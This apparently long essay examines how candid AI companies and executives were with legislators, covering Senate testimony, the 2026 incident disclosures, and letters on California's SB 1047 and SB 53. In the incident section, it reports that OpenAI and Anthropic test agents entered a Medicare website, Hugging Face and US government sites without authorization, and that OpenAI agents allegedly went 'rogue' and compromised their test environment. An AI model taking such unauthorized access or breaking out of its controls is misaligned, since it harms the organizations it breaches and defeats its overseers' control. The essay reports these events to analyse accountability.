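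A harder case for Anthropic is its pitch to investors. In April 2023 TechCrunch published details of the pitch, in which the company planned a model ten times as capable as the best then available and predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. Amodei was warning senators about models from roughly the same years. His written testimony concentrated on their dangers and on Anthropic's safety research, and a senator could have come away without realizing how hard the company was competing to build them. This omission is less harmful than one about unpublished test results, because the pitch was already in the press, but it is the same kind of omission that critics object to in Altman's case.

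### Copyright in Washington and London

Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Altman in 2023 whether he could commit not to train ChatGPT, the music generator Jukebox or OpenAI's other models on artists' copyrighted works without their consent. He replied that Jukebox was a research release, not a product. Blackburn brought up Napster, they discussed how little Jukebox was used, and Altman never said whether he could make the commitment.

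This is very close to Samuel Bronston's answer about his Swiss bank accounts. Blackburn made such an answer easier by asking about three things in one question, which let Altman respond to the least important. He had also just told her that "creators deserve control over how their creations are used". A listener could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI asked for permission, or soon would.

OpenAI later gave a much plainer answer in written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. In that evidence, widely reported in January 2024, the company said that it would be "impossible" to train leading models without copyrighted material and that, in its view, copyright law did not forbid training on it. If Altman had told Blackburn this, she would have known that the answer to her question was no. OpenAI almost certainly knew in May 2023 what it trained its models on, so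 the exchange fails all three parts of the test, and more clearly than the equity answer does.

The British evidence was more candid, but it was also slanted. A committee member reading quickly might have confused needing copyrighted works with needing them for free. This did little to help OpenAI. Unlike Coons, who had nobody to ask about the safety board, the committee also had evidence from well-informed opponents, the publishers and other rights holders. Its report in February 2024 said that it was unfair for technology companies to use copyrighted works commercially without permission or payment.

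### Correcting an earlier statement

A statement can be accurate when a witness makes it and become misleading later. A duty to correct would require the witness to tell the official when an earlier statement was wrong or no longer holds. Patent applicants have such a duty, but congressional witnesses mostly do not. Senator Blumenthal did leave the record of the 2023 hearing open for a week, which gave Altman time to add a line about Y Combinator.

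Jensen Huang's statements about chip smuggling can be compared with the frontier developers' testimony. He runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that most of those developers use to train their models. The United States restricts sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. In May 2025, Huang said in Taiwan that there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips. Later that year, American prosecutors announced several smuggling cases involving Nvidia chips. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls.

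Huang at least told the senators plainly that he no longer believed his 2025 statement. He had made it to the press, not to Congress, but officials deciding on export rules would have heard it, so it made sense to correct it in front of them. The correction was less useful because it came after the prosecutions, when the senators hardly needed him to tell them. The most important question is when Nvidia first had good reason to doubt the statement. Huang should have spoken up that summer if the company's own sales or repair records pointed to smuggling then, but he had much less to correct if he learned of it from the prosecutors.

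A forecast or a plan needs less correction if the witness hedged it when testifying. In 2023 Altman told Senator Josh Hawley that OpenAI did not have an advertising business and would love people to use ChatGPT less because the company was short of chips. Senator Cory Booker then asked whether OpenAI would ever run ads, and Altman said, "I wouldn't say never." OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. Hawley might feel misled if he had heard only the first answer, but Booker's precise question drew out the qualification, so Altman did not owe either senator a letter correcting his testimony.

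His reversal on licensing falls somewhere in between. There are decent arguments that he owed nobody an explanation. Licensing was a policy opinion, not a fact about OpenAI, and he reversed himself in public. The 2025 hearing was also before a different committee, whose members could have asked what had changed. And witnesses might become reluctant to suggest anything to Congress if they had to explain every change of view.

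Altman based his call for licensing on a judgment about where the technology was heading, and OpenAI knew more about that than any senator. A legislator drafting a licensing bill in 2025 needed to know why Altman's advice had changed. He might have come to think the models less dangerous, the government less competent, or Chinese developers closer to catching up, and each reason would call for a different bill. A witness who returns to the same legislature with the opposite advice should therefore say so and give the reason, even if nobody asks. This need not be a legal duty, and it would take about two sentences of an opening statement.

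## Telling officials about incidents: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their models had entered other organizations' systems without permission, and each company had to decide when to tell the people affected and their governments. Unlike Senator Kennedy, who could ask Altman how much money he made, Australian officials could not have asked OpenAI why one of its agents had been inside a Medicare website, because they did not know about it.

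Until a company speaks, its silence about such an incident is a pure omission, so there is no statement to examine under the three-part test for selective emphasis. The question is whether the company should have volunteered the information, and how soon.

### The Medicare breach

An agency called Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's national health insurance system. On June 18, US time, an unreleased OpenAI model got into a Medicare statistics website and retrieved data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

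OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old test and training runs, a search it began after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the breach public and criticized OpenAI's response, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

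OpenAI took almost three months to report the breach, but not all of that was a failure of candor. For up to 54 days it apparently had no record of the breach and so couldn't have reported it, though not noticing for that long may be a failure of a different kind. The nine days after the email were mostly the government's fault. The 29 days in between are the hardest to defend. Services Australia was already working on a fix by September 14, the first working day after the weekend, so it could presumably have fixed the flaw in mid-August if told then. While the flaw remained open, anyone else who found it could have used it.

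OpenAI had other business with the Australian government at the time. On August 20, eight days after OpenAI documented the breach, Parliament set up a joint committee on AI whose subjects included national security. *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing the government to let them train models on more Australian content in return for a bigger local presence. Ministers considering such a deal would have wanted to know that one of the companies had been inside a government website. OpenAI had lodged a submission with the joint committee by late September. If it did so before September 10, and the submission discussed safety without mentioning the breach, that would be selective emphasis as well as silence.

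The email was mostly accurate. OpenAI wrote that one of its models had read internal files on the server, that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that it would brief the agency's security staff. But OpenAI described the incident as a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an inbox for outsiders reporting flaws. Four days later the agency's head of information security was still telling colleagues about "a potential vulnerability." That may simply be how agencies talk before they have checked a report, or the heading and address may have led staff to file the email as a bug report when a foreign company was admitting that its own software had broken in.

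### The invitations and the apology

Two Australian committees took up the matter. One was a Senate inquiry into AI and data centers, chaired by Senator Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens, a minor party. It invited Altman and Amodei to a hearing in Canberra on October 1. "This can't all be done behind closed doors," Hanson-Young said.

Neither Altman nor Amodei attended. Stan (2026) reports in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* that both companies said the invitation came too late, having arrived only at the end of the previous week, and that Anthropic asked for another date. This is a reasonable excuse for missing one hearing. Five days later, however, OpenAI flew its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to Sydney for the joint committee, which had not asked for either chief executive. A Senate committee has little practical power over an executive who stays in California,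 so a company in this position can largely choose which legislators question it and whom it sends.

Kwon opened his testimony on October 6 with an apology. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," he said, as quoted in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). He said OpenAI had delayed because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to those affected. The company had since decided that "it is better to inform, even with partial information," and would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. It was also reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025.

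In his most useful answer, he conceded that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written to it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). This reflects well on the company in one way, because it reported something it could probably have kept secret. It also shows how completely the agency depended on OpenAI. By then OpenAI's agents were known to have accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and the company had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

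### Anthropic's turn

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified at the same hearing that the company knew of no unauthorized access to Australian government systems: "We haven't found anything like this, and we have looked." He added that Anthropic would have notified the government of any breach "within a matter of days or sooner." Pearlman took this as a dig at OpenAI.

Anthropic had some grounds for the boast. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later, and found within a day that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations. It notified them on July 27 and published an account on July 30.

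But two days after Orr spoke, Anthropic told US officials that its models had taken unintended actions on American government websites, and it published a report the next evening, a Friday. The sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), and Anthropic judged the behavior less severe than in earlier incidents.

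Some officials were angry about the timing. Amodei had attended a gathering with President Trump in late September without mentioning the incidents. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete, and that it was working with the administration's AI task force on a process for reporting incidents. AI companies told Curi that the existing process was not straightforward.

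| Incident | When the company found it | When it gave notice | Delay after finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics website | By August 12 | September 10 | At least 29 days |
| Anthropic: three organizations | July 24 | July 27 | 3 days |
| Anthropic: a fourth organization | August | By the time of its September report | Unclear |
| Anthropic: US government websites | Unclear | October 8 | Unclear |

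The official's accusation depends on when Anthropic discovered the incidents, which is the date missing from the last row. If Anthropic already knew about them when Amodei met Trump, he kept quiet about them to the people with the most obvious interest in knowing. The lack of a clear reporting process would be a poor excuse, because a chief executive meeting the president can tell him directly. If Anthropic found them in October, Amodei had nothing to disclose. Curi's report does not give the date of discovery, so the charge remains an allegation.

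Orr's testimony is hard to judge. His answer about Australian systems may well have been true, and the committee was mainly interested in Australia. But his remark about "days or sooner" suggested that Anthropic promptly tells governments about incidents on their websites. Since Anthropic says that it waited for its reviews to finish, and they had finished by October 8, it probably knew on October 6 of at least some incidents that it had not yet reported. Orr ran the safeguards work and would have been well placed to know. He could have given the committee a fairer picture, without naming anyone, by saying something like "we are looking into some incidents elsewhere and will report them shortly."

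In Washington, Anthropic also gave essentially the explanation that Kwon had just apologized for in Sydney. Both companies held back because they wanted to finish investigating. OpenAI's delay was long and is well documented, while Anthropic's may have lasted only a few days, so OpenAI is more to blame on the present evidence. But if waiting for the full facts was a mistake in the Medicare case, Anthropic needs a better defense than an unfinished review.

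### Does early notice mislead too?

A serious argument for waiting is that a company reporting a breach on the first day of its investigation may get the number of victims wrong or raise a false alarm. Officials might then act on inaccurate information, which candor is supposed to prevent.

Anthropic's first report on its incidents was incomplete. In July, the company said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and had identified three incidents. A reader would naturally conclude that there were only three. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found more runs with internet access that its search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic attributed the gap partly to its "desire to disclose incidents quickly", and then widened the search to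 roughly 481 million records.

The July report left a false impression, but it was an honest error. The count matched what Anthropic knew at the time, and the company corrected it in September. The three organizations also learned in July that someone had been in their systems. If Anthropic had waited until it was sure of the total, they would have found out at least several weeks later, and the delay would not have helped the fourth organization.

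Partial information misleads mainly when a company presents it as complete. Suppose OpenAI had written to Services Australia on August 14: "One of our models entered your statistics website in June. We don't yet know whether it saw patient records." The agency would have been worried, but it would have known that the question about the records was still open. Without such a message, its staff had no reason to think that OpenAI's software had been there at all, which left them with a less accurate picture than a cautious early notice would have. With that notice, the agency could also have checked its own servers and might have settled the question about patient records sooner than OpenAI could alone.

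The argument for waiting is stronger for public announcements than for private notice to the affected agency. News that an AI agent had entered a Medicare website, with no assurance about patient records, could have frightened millions of people for weeks over data that turned out to be statistics. A private message to the agency's security staff carries much less of this risk. The emails and texts show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to. A company can therefore tell the agency at once and give both sides some time before telling the public, which is roughly the order Anthropic followed in July.

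Early notice burdens officials when there are many false alarms. Services Australia's analysts worked overnight to check OpenAI's report, and small agencies may not have anyone to do that. If companies reported every suspicious line in millions of records, officials would be overwhelmed, like patent examiners given too many references. This justifies a quick preliminary check before reporting, but OpenAI was past that stage by August 12. American nuclear operators have two working days to report significant safety information. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report by August 14.

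Companies may also hold back because they fear officials will use an early admission against them. Australia has already tried to address this fear for ordinary cyberattacks. The bill described in Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25* gave businesses 72 hours to report a ransomware payment and restricted how officials could share what companies told the national cyber security coordinator.

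### Letters from Congress

On August 10, after the first incidents became public, the office of Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, released three letters. One asked Speaker Mike Johnson for public hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath about what had caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent and what regulation would prevent a repeat. The other two went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty-nine members signed the OpenAI letter, which contained 23 questions and set a deadline of August 24, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026).

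Casar could not make anyone answer because his party was in the minority. The House majority chooses the committee chairs, who decide which hearings take place. A committee issues a subpoena by majority vote or through its chair, so the minority cannot obtain one by itself. House rules let minority members call some witnesses of their own at a hearing the majority has scheduled, but they can't force those witnesses to come. Any hearing or subpoena therefore depended on Johnson and his fellow Republicans. Johnson had met Altman in June and called the meeting productive. Altman argued against government approval of new models during that visit.

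The companies faced little legal risk from the letters. OpenAI could have ignored the questions, and section 1001, the federal false-statements law, probably would not have covered even a false answer to individual members.

OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by August 12, two days after Casar's letter to the company and 12 days before his deadline. If Casar asked about other incidents in any of his 23 questions, a candid reply would have had to mention a breach that OpenAI did not report to Australia for another two and a half weeks. The company could reasonably have wanted to tell Australia first, but that would have been another reason to notify Australia in August.

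Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, was in a stronger position because he chaired the Senate's Subcommittee on Disaster Management. A chairman can call a hearing, and a false reply to a subcommittee's investigation is much more likely to be a crime than one to Casar. In September Hawley wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face hack. His letter, quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026), alleged that OpenAI had seen its agents going "rogue" and had kept the tests running. Hawley alleged that the company knew by May that its agents were doing things it had not approved, and that in early July its leaders restarted tests in an environment they knew the agents had compromised.

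Hawley's allegations are about recklessness more than candor. An agent that misbehaves inside a company's own systems has not yet harmed anyone else, and officials would soon stop reading if developers reported every case. But if OpenAI's leaders knew in early July that their agents were breaking out of controls and did not understand why, they had a reason to warn someone before the agents reached Hugging Face. Establishing what they knew would require OpenAI's internal messages, which a committee with subpoena power could demand. The Federal Trade Commission can also demand documents, and Curi reports that it is developing an investigation of both companies.

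### Replacing goodwill with a rule

On October 12, Australia's joint committee wrote to Albanese recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee did not want to rely on companies to disclose these themselves, and its letter cited the delay between June and September. One senator was worried about political interference after the government allegedly vetted the letter, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026).

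The government's own inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, similarly found that the timing and method of OpenAI's first notice were "inadequate", though it called the company's cooperation since then constructive. It also faulted the government, whose procedures were designed for malicious attacks and did not alert senior officials to the wider implications early on. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within fixed deadlines.

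Albanese announced on November 10 that Australia would create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026). The joint committee published its final report later that month, before its November 30 deadline. It made more than 40 recommendations, including the regulator and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI (Dynamic Business, *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*). None of these measures is law yet. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the country's AI rules.

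OpenAI and Anthropic both told the joint committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting, but its effect would depend on how the rules were written. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have cut OpenAI's 29-day delay to a few days. It would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery, and it would give companies a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI said that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records, and both companies began their searches only after the Hugging Face hack. A reporting law would probably also need to require regular searches, or give outside experts enough access to do some of the searching.

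## Company letters on California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Australian officials had no way of knowing about the Medicare breach until OpenAI told them, but a legislator who receives a company's letter about a bill can check some of the letter against the bill. In the summer of 2024, developers, investors and trade associations sent California officials many letters about SB 1047, most of them against it.

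### The bill and the claims about it

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed would have required developers to have safety protocols and a way to shut models down, undergo audits, and report incidents. It would have banned them from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. A senior officer would have had to send the Attorney General a yearly statement on what harm the model could do. The bill would also have protected employees who took concerns to the state and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations.

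LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions of SB 1047 between June 5 and August 22, so a claim about the bill that was accurate in June could be wrong by the end of August. A fair reader would judge each letter against the version in print when the company wrote it.

The letters contain forecasts, policy judgments and claims about a bill's text, and the duty of candor differs for each. When making a claim about the text, which anyone can check against the bill, the writer should describe the current version and mention any clause that limits the provision. Because a forecast can't be checked before the vote, the writer should give the basis for it and show how confident the company really is. A policy judgment, such as "Congress should handle this", compares the bill with an alternative, which the writer should describe honestly, including how likely it is to happen.

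### OpenAI's letter

On August 21, 2024, OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047 (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon accurately said that the bill addressed chemical, biological and nuclear risks through safety protocols, had the Attorney General enforce them, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. He objected that these were national security matters, arguing that federal agencies had the expertise and that states would compete with them for scarce staff.

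Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. This is nearly right, since Kwon objected to state officials running the safety rules but named no duty on developers that OpenAI thought unreasonable or could not meet. Wiener also said OpenAI had acknowledged that the core provisions were "reasonable and implementable", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Kwon had written only that OpenAI supported "the intent behind some of its provisions."

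Kwon's letter did not say whether OpenAI could comply with the bill. OpenAI presumably had a view, and legislators could have used it. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom the same day that the burden was probably feasible "for companies like ours." Kwon's silence was a pure omission, but it probably misled few people, since Wiener and the Assembly's staff had been pointing out all summer that the large developers already claimed to do this kind of testing.

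Kwon's forecast is harder to defend. He wrote that SB 1047 would slow innovation and "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state." For support, he quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had warned of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. Her letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, also cited Meta's recent decision not to release some advanced AI systems in Europe as a reason for the worry. Kwon left out that example and presented the harm to California as certain, so legislators got a stronger forecast than Lofgren's with less evidence for it.

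Kwon also reported that members of California's congressional delegation had urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed "in its current form." They did so on August 15, before an Assembly committee amended it. On August 19 they wrote to the Assembly's speaker that the bill had since been "amended substantially" but still had substantial problems (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Someone reading Kwon's letter on August 21 would have taken "current form" to mean the amended bill. If OpenAI knew about the second letter, its emphasis was selective, but only mildly so, because the members still had serious objections.

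OpenAI's main argument, that Washington should regulate frontier models, was a policy judgment. Kwon wrote that members of Congress had presented "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models" and gave three examples that OpenAI had endorsed. As he described them, one would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, one would widen access to AI research resources, and one would support AI education. None of those provisions sets a rule for frontier developers. Kwon also cited OpenAI's safety commitments to the White House, which he described as voluntary.

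If SB 1047 failed, the realistic alternative was to rely on voluntary promises and hope that Congress would act. Kwon did not estimate how likely Congress was to do so. Anthropic agreed that national security might in theory be best handled by the federal government, but told Newsom it was concerned that Congress would not act in time. An official who read only OpenAI's letter could easily have thought that binding federal rules were closer than they were.

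Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting that it covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them. He did not accept OpenAI's main argument. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) reproduces, he rejected the view that California had no role in AI risks that touch national security. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

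### The former employees' letter

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely. On August 22 they answered Kwon in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), addressed to Newsom and the Legislature's leaders. The letter made several charges, some stronger than others.

Their best point was that the federal measures OpenAI cited were no substitute for SB 1047. They wrote that none of those measures protected whistleblowers or stopped a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. Kwon's own descriptions of the three bills support that claim.

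They also wrote that OpenAI had already "largely agreed" to the bill's requirements in its voluntary commitments. This is true of safety protocols and testing, but less true of yearly outside audits. A company can also reasonably promise to do something without wanting to be liable in court for how well it does it.

They called the fear of an exodus "contrived" because OpenAI had made a similar threat about the EU AI Act and then stayed. That precedent counts against OpenAI's forecast, but OpenAI could have meant the earlier threat and dropped it when the proposed law changed. The reports they cited date from May 2023, a month before Parliament approved the version with the shorter list of duties for general-purpose models.

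Their most serious charge was that Altman had acted in bad faith by repeatedly calling for regulation and then opposing it once "actual regulation is on the table." OpenAI rejected this as a "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047" and pointed to its preference for federal rules, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*. This reply has some merit, because a person can want a federal licensing agency and still oppose a state law. But SB 1047 would have required much less than the licensing Altman had recommended to the Senate, and OpenAI never told Wiener which version of his bill, if any, it could have accepted. The charge is therefore plausible, but proving it would take evidence of what OpenAI's executives expected from Congress.

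The two critics made one error of their own when they quoted Anthropic as concluding that the bill "presents a feasible compliance burden", omitting the word "likely" just before the phrase.

### Could developers go to jail?

In June 2024 the startup investor Y Combinator circulated a letter that more than 130 founders signed. The letter warned that SB 1047's perjury penalty could send developers "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software."

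The founders' claim was false when they made it, although the bill did mention perjury at the time. The text in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required a senior officer to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the company had complied, and to describe what critical harms the model might reasonably cause. An officer could have gone to jail for lying in that document but not for honestly failing to foresee a misuse, because perjury requires a statement that the speaker knows or believes to be false.

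Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) called it a "scare tactic". He also criticized the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) for writing that the bill would impose "in some cases criminal liability" on developers. That statement was literally true, but it was a half-truth because it omitted that the crime was lying to the government.

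In its August 2 reply, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but argued that an officer would have to swear to guesses about unlikely disasters and might face charges for leaving one out. Prosecutors would have had trouble winning such a case. The firm argued more persuasively that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certifications less informative. American patent examiners have a similar complaint about applicants who submit too many references.

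By the time the Legislature passed the bill at the end of August, the yearly statement no longer mentioned perjury. Anyone who repeated the jail claim after that was describing an earlier version of the bill.

Andreessen Horowitz also misapplied one of the bill's thresholds. It argued that at least three existing models already exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 computing operations, and that the number of covered models would probably triple within a year. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning (further training) of a model that the bill already covered. The firm was counting the computing power used in the original training of Google's Gemini Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. The threshold for original training was 10^26, and Wiener wrote in July that no public model had reached it. The firm was right that the fine-tuning clause had no minimum cost, which could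 in principle have caught a startup. Lawmakers later added a minimum of $10 million.

Wiener also made a mistake while correcting other people's errors. He told the investors that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. According to the committee's June summary, the bill also allowed action over "an imminent risk or threat to public safety", and the civil penalty did not depend on harm. Legislators need accurate descriptions from a bill's sponsor at least as much as from its opponents.

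### Forecasts and their support

Andreessen Horowitz gave more evidence than OpenAI for the prediction that companies would leave California. It wrote that California had ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs, and that firms such as Tesla had moved or expanded elsewhere. Legislators could check these claims, which show that companies do leave California, but the moves came before SB 1047 and had many causes. The firm's better example was that Apple and Meta had recently held back AI products in the European Union. This supports a forecast that some companies would withhold models from Californians, but not that they would move away.

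Wiener's own precedent was California's 2018 privacy law. Its opponents had told lawmakers that "everyone was going to leave California", and it did not happen, he said in remarks quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. One law on another subject is weak evidence too. Wiener also argued that moving would be pointless because the bill would apply to any developer doing business in the state. The bill's definition of a developer did not mention California. Andreessen Horowitz answered that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders, so a company might escape the bill by moving. Both sides presented a disputed legal question as settled.

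Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment." To weigh this forecast, an official would need to know which jurisdictions Google had compared. The Assembly's staff had already noted that the EU's threshold for its comparable rules was a tenth of California's, which made the EU look stricter in at least one respect.

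In a June 2024 letter, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, similarly predicted that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California." He also made more useful claims about the bill's text, objecting to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to "unrealistic obligations" on companies that release their models openly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The June text did require tests good enough to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, and nobody had agreed on what such tests were. Anthropic made the same complaint a month later, and the final bill required "reasonable care" instead.

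Sherman's point about open models also had a basis. The shutdown duty did not extend to copies outside a developer's control, as Wiener said in reply to similar complaints. But developers still had to assess the risks of modified copies, and a company that lets anyone download its model, as Meta does, can't know how people will modify it.

The Markup noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters. Kwon did not mention the protections. These omissions are fairly harmless, since anyone could read the provisions in the bill and the companies had not claimed to cover everything in it.

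The trade associations were less careful about evidence. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) dismissed the harms that the bill addressed as "theoretical" because nobody had yet used an AI model to cause mass casualties. Its next paragraph called the damage to California's economy "all too real", although that damage was also theoretical because the bill was not in force. Demanding past examples for one side's forecast but not the other's gives the official a slanted view of both. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the venture capital industry's association, was more careful, predicting consequences that "could" stifle innovation.

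### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee on July 23 that it did not support SB 1047 but would if lawmakers made all of its proposed changes. The company argued that AI safety was too new for the state to dictate methods. It said developers should publish a safety protocol of their own design, tell the truth about it, and share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

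| Anthropic's request in July | The bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Abolished, though a board and an existing agency kept some of its powers |
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risk | Main fines only after harm or an imminent threat; court orders possible for any violation |
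| Count the quality of a protocol when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed from the yearly statement |
| Remove a rule on uniform pricing | Removed |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Kept at 72 hours |
| Exclude contractors from whistleblower protections | Kept |

After the main round of amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original." The company wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added that "we are not certain of this." It then set out the bill's advantages and its own remaining concerns, including the auditing rules and the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. The letter was more candid than OpenAI's in one important respect, because it showed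 Newsom which provisions Anthropic disliked and how much each mattered to the company. It was also a weaker endorsement than people sometimes remember, and the next day Silicon Republic listed Anthropic among the bill's opponents.

Some of Anthropic's claims deserve the same scrutiny as OpenAI's. In its July letter, the company said the checks on cloud customers duplicated "existing federal requirements" but named none, so legislators would have had to find out for themselves whether such rules were in force and covered the same customers. In August, it told Newsom that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years. It cited its work with experts on biological and cyber threats but gave no results that his staff could examine.

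Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that they disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested, but did not say which. The most contentious was probably the one on enforcement. Silicon Republic reported that the amended bill no longer let the Attorney General sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. That was a large concession in a bill about mass casualties, which no later payment can undo. For a first violation, the developer of a model at the $100 million threshold would have faced a fine of about $10 million, compared with the $500 million in damage that the bill used to define some catastrophes. Courts could also have added damages.

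Anthropic had openly explained that it wanted the change because the state might be wrong about what works and companies needed room to experiment. Critics can reject that reasoning without accusing the company of hiding anything. Lawmakers also went further than Anthropic had asked. It wanted the state to keep enforcing honesty before any harm occurred, but under the final text a developer that lied about its protocol apparently faced a court order but no fine unless harm or an imminent threat resulted.

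### SB 53 a year later

SB 53 closely resembles the bill Anthropic sketched in July 2024. Developers write and publish their own frameworks and must not mislead anyone about them. They normally have 15 days to report an incident, and the whistleblower protections do not cover contractors. Anthropic supported SB 53. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed OpenAI, Google and Meta as neither supporters nor opponents, but cautioned that some groups might not have updated their positions after late amendments.

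OpenAI's absence from the list fits poorly with its 2024 letter. SB 53 also deals with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and California's Attorney General also enforces it. If OpenAI opposed SB 1047 because it thought states should stay out of national security, it had the same reason to oppose SB 53. Perhaps the company had changed its mind, decided that a light state law was not worth opposing, or made its case somewhere other than the committee. But the duties in SB 1047 may also have bothered OpenAI more than Kwon let on, in which case his letter gave legislators the wrong idea of what would satisfy the company.

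Anthropic's support for SB 53 is mostly consistent with what it wrote in 2024. In both years it preferred federal rules in principle and doubted that Congress would move quickly enough. But its 2024 letter to Newsom listed a hard incentive to make safety plans effective as one of three essentials for a good law. It warned that under transparency rules alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 fines large developers that break their own frameworks, but it does not require the frameworks to be effective, and it drops SB 1047's provisions on liability for catastrophes. In the letter that the committee quotes, Anthropic praised the transparency rules at length and conceded only that no major legislation is perfect. The letter would have been more informative to legislators if it had said that the bill lacked something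 Anthropic had earlier called essential.

Anthropic also wrote in 2025 that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued last year's efforts." That fairly summarizes its objections in July 2024 but is a less fair description of the amended bill, whose safety protocols Anthropic had called "flexible" that August.

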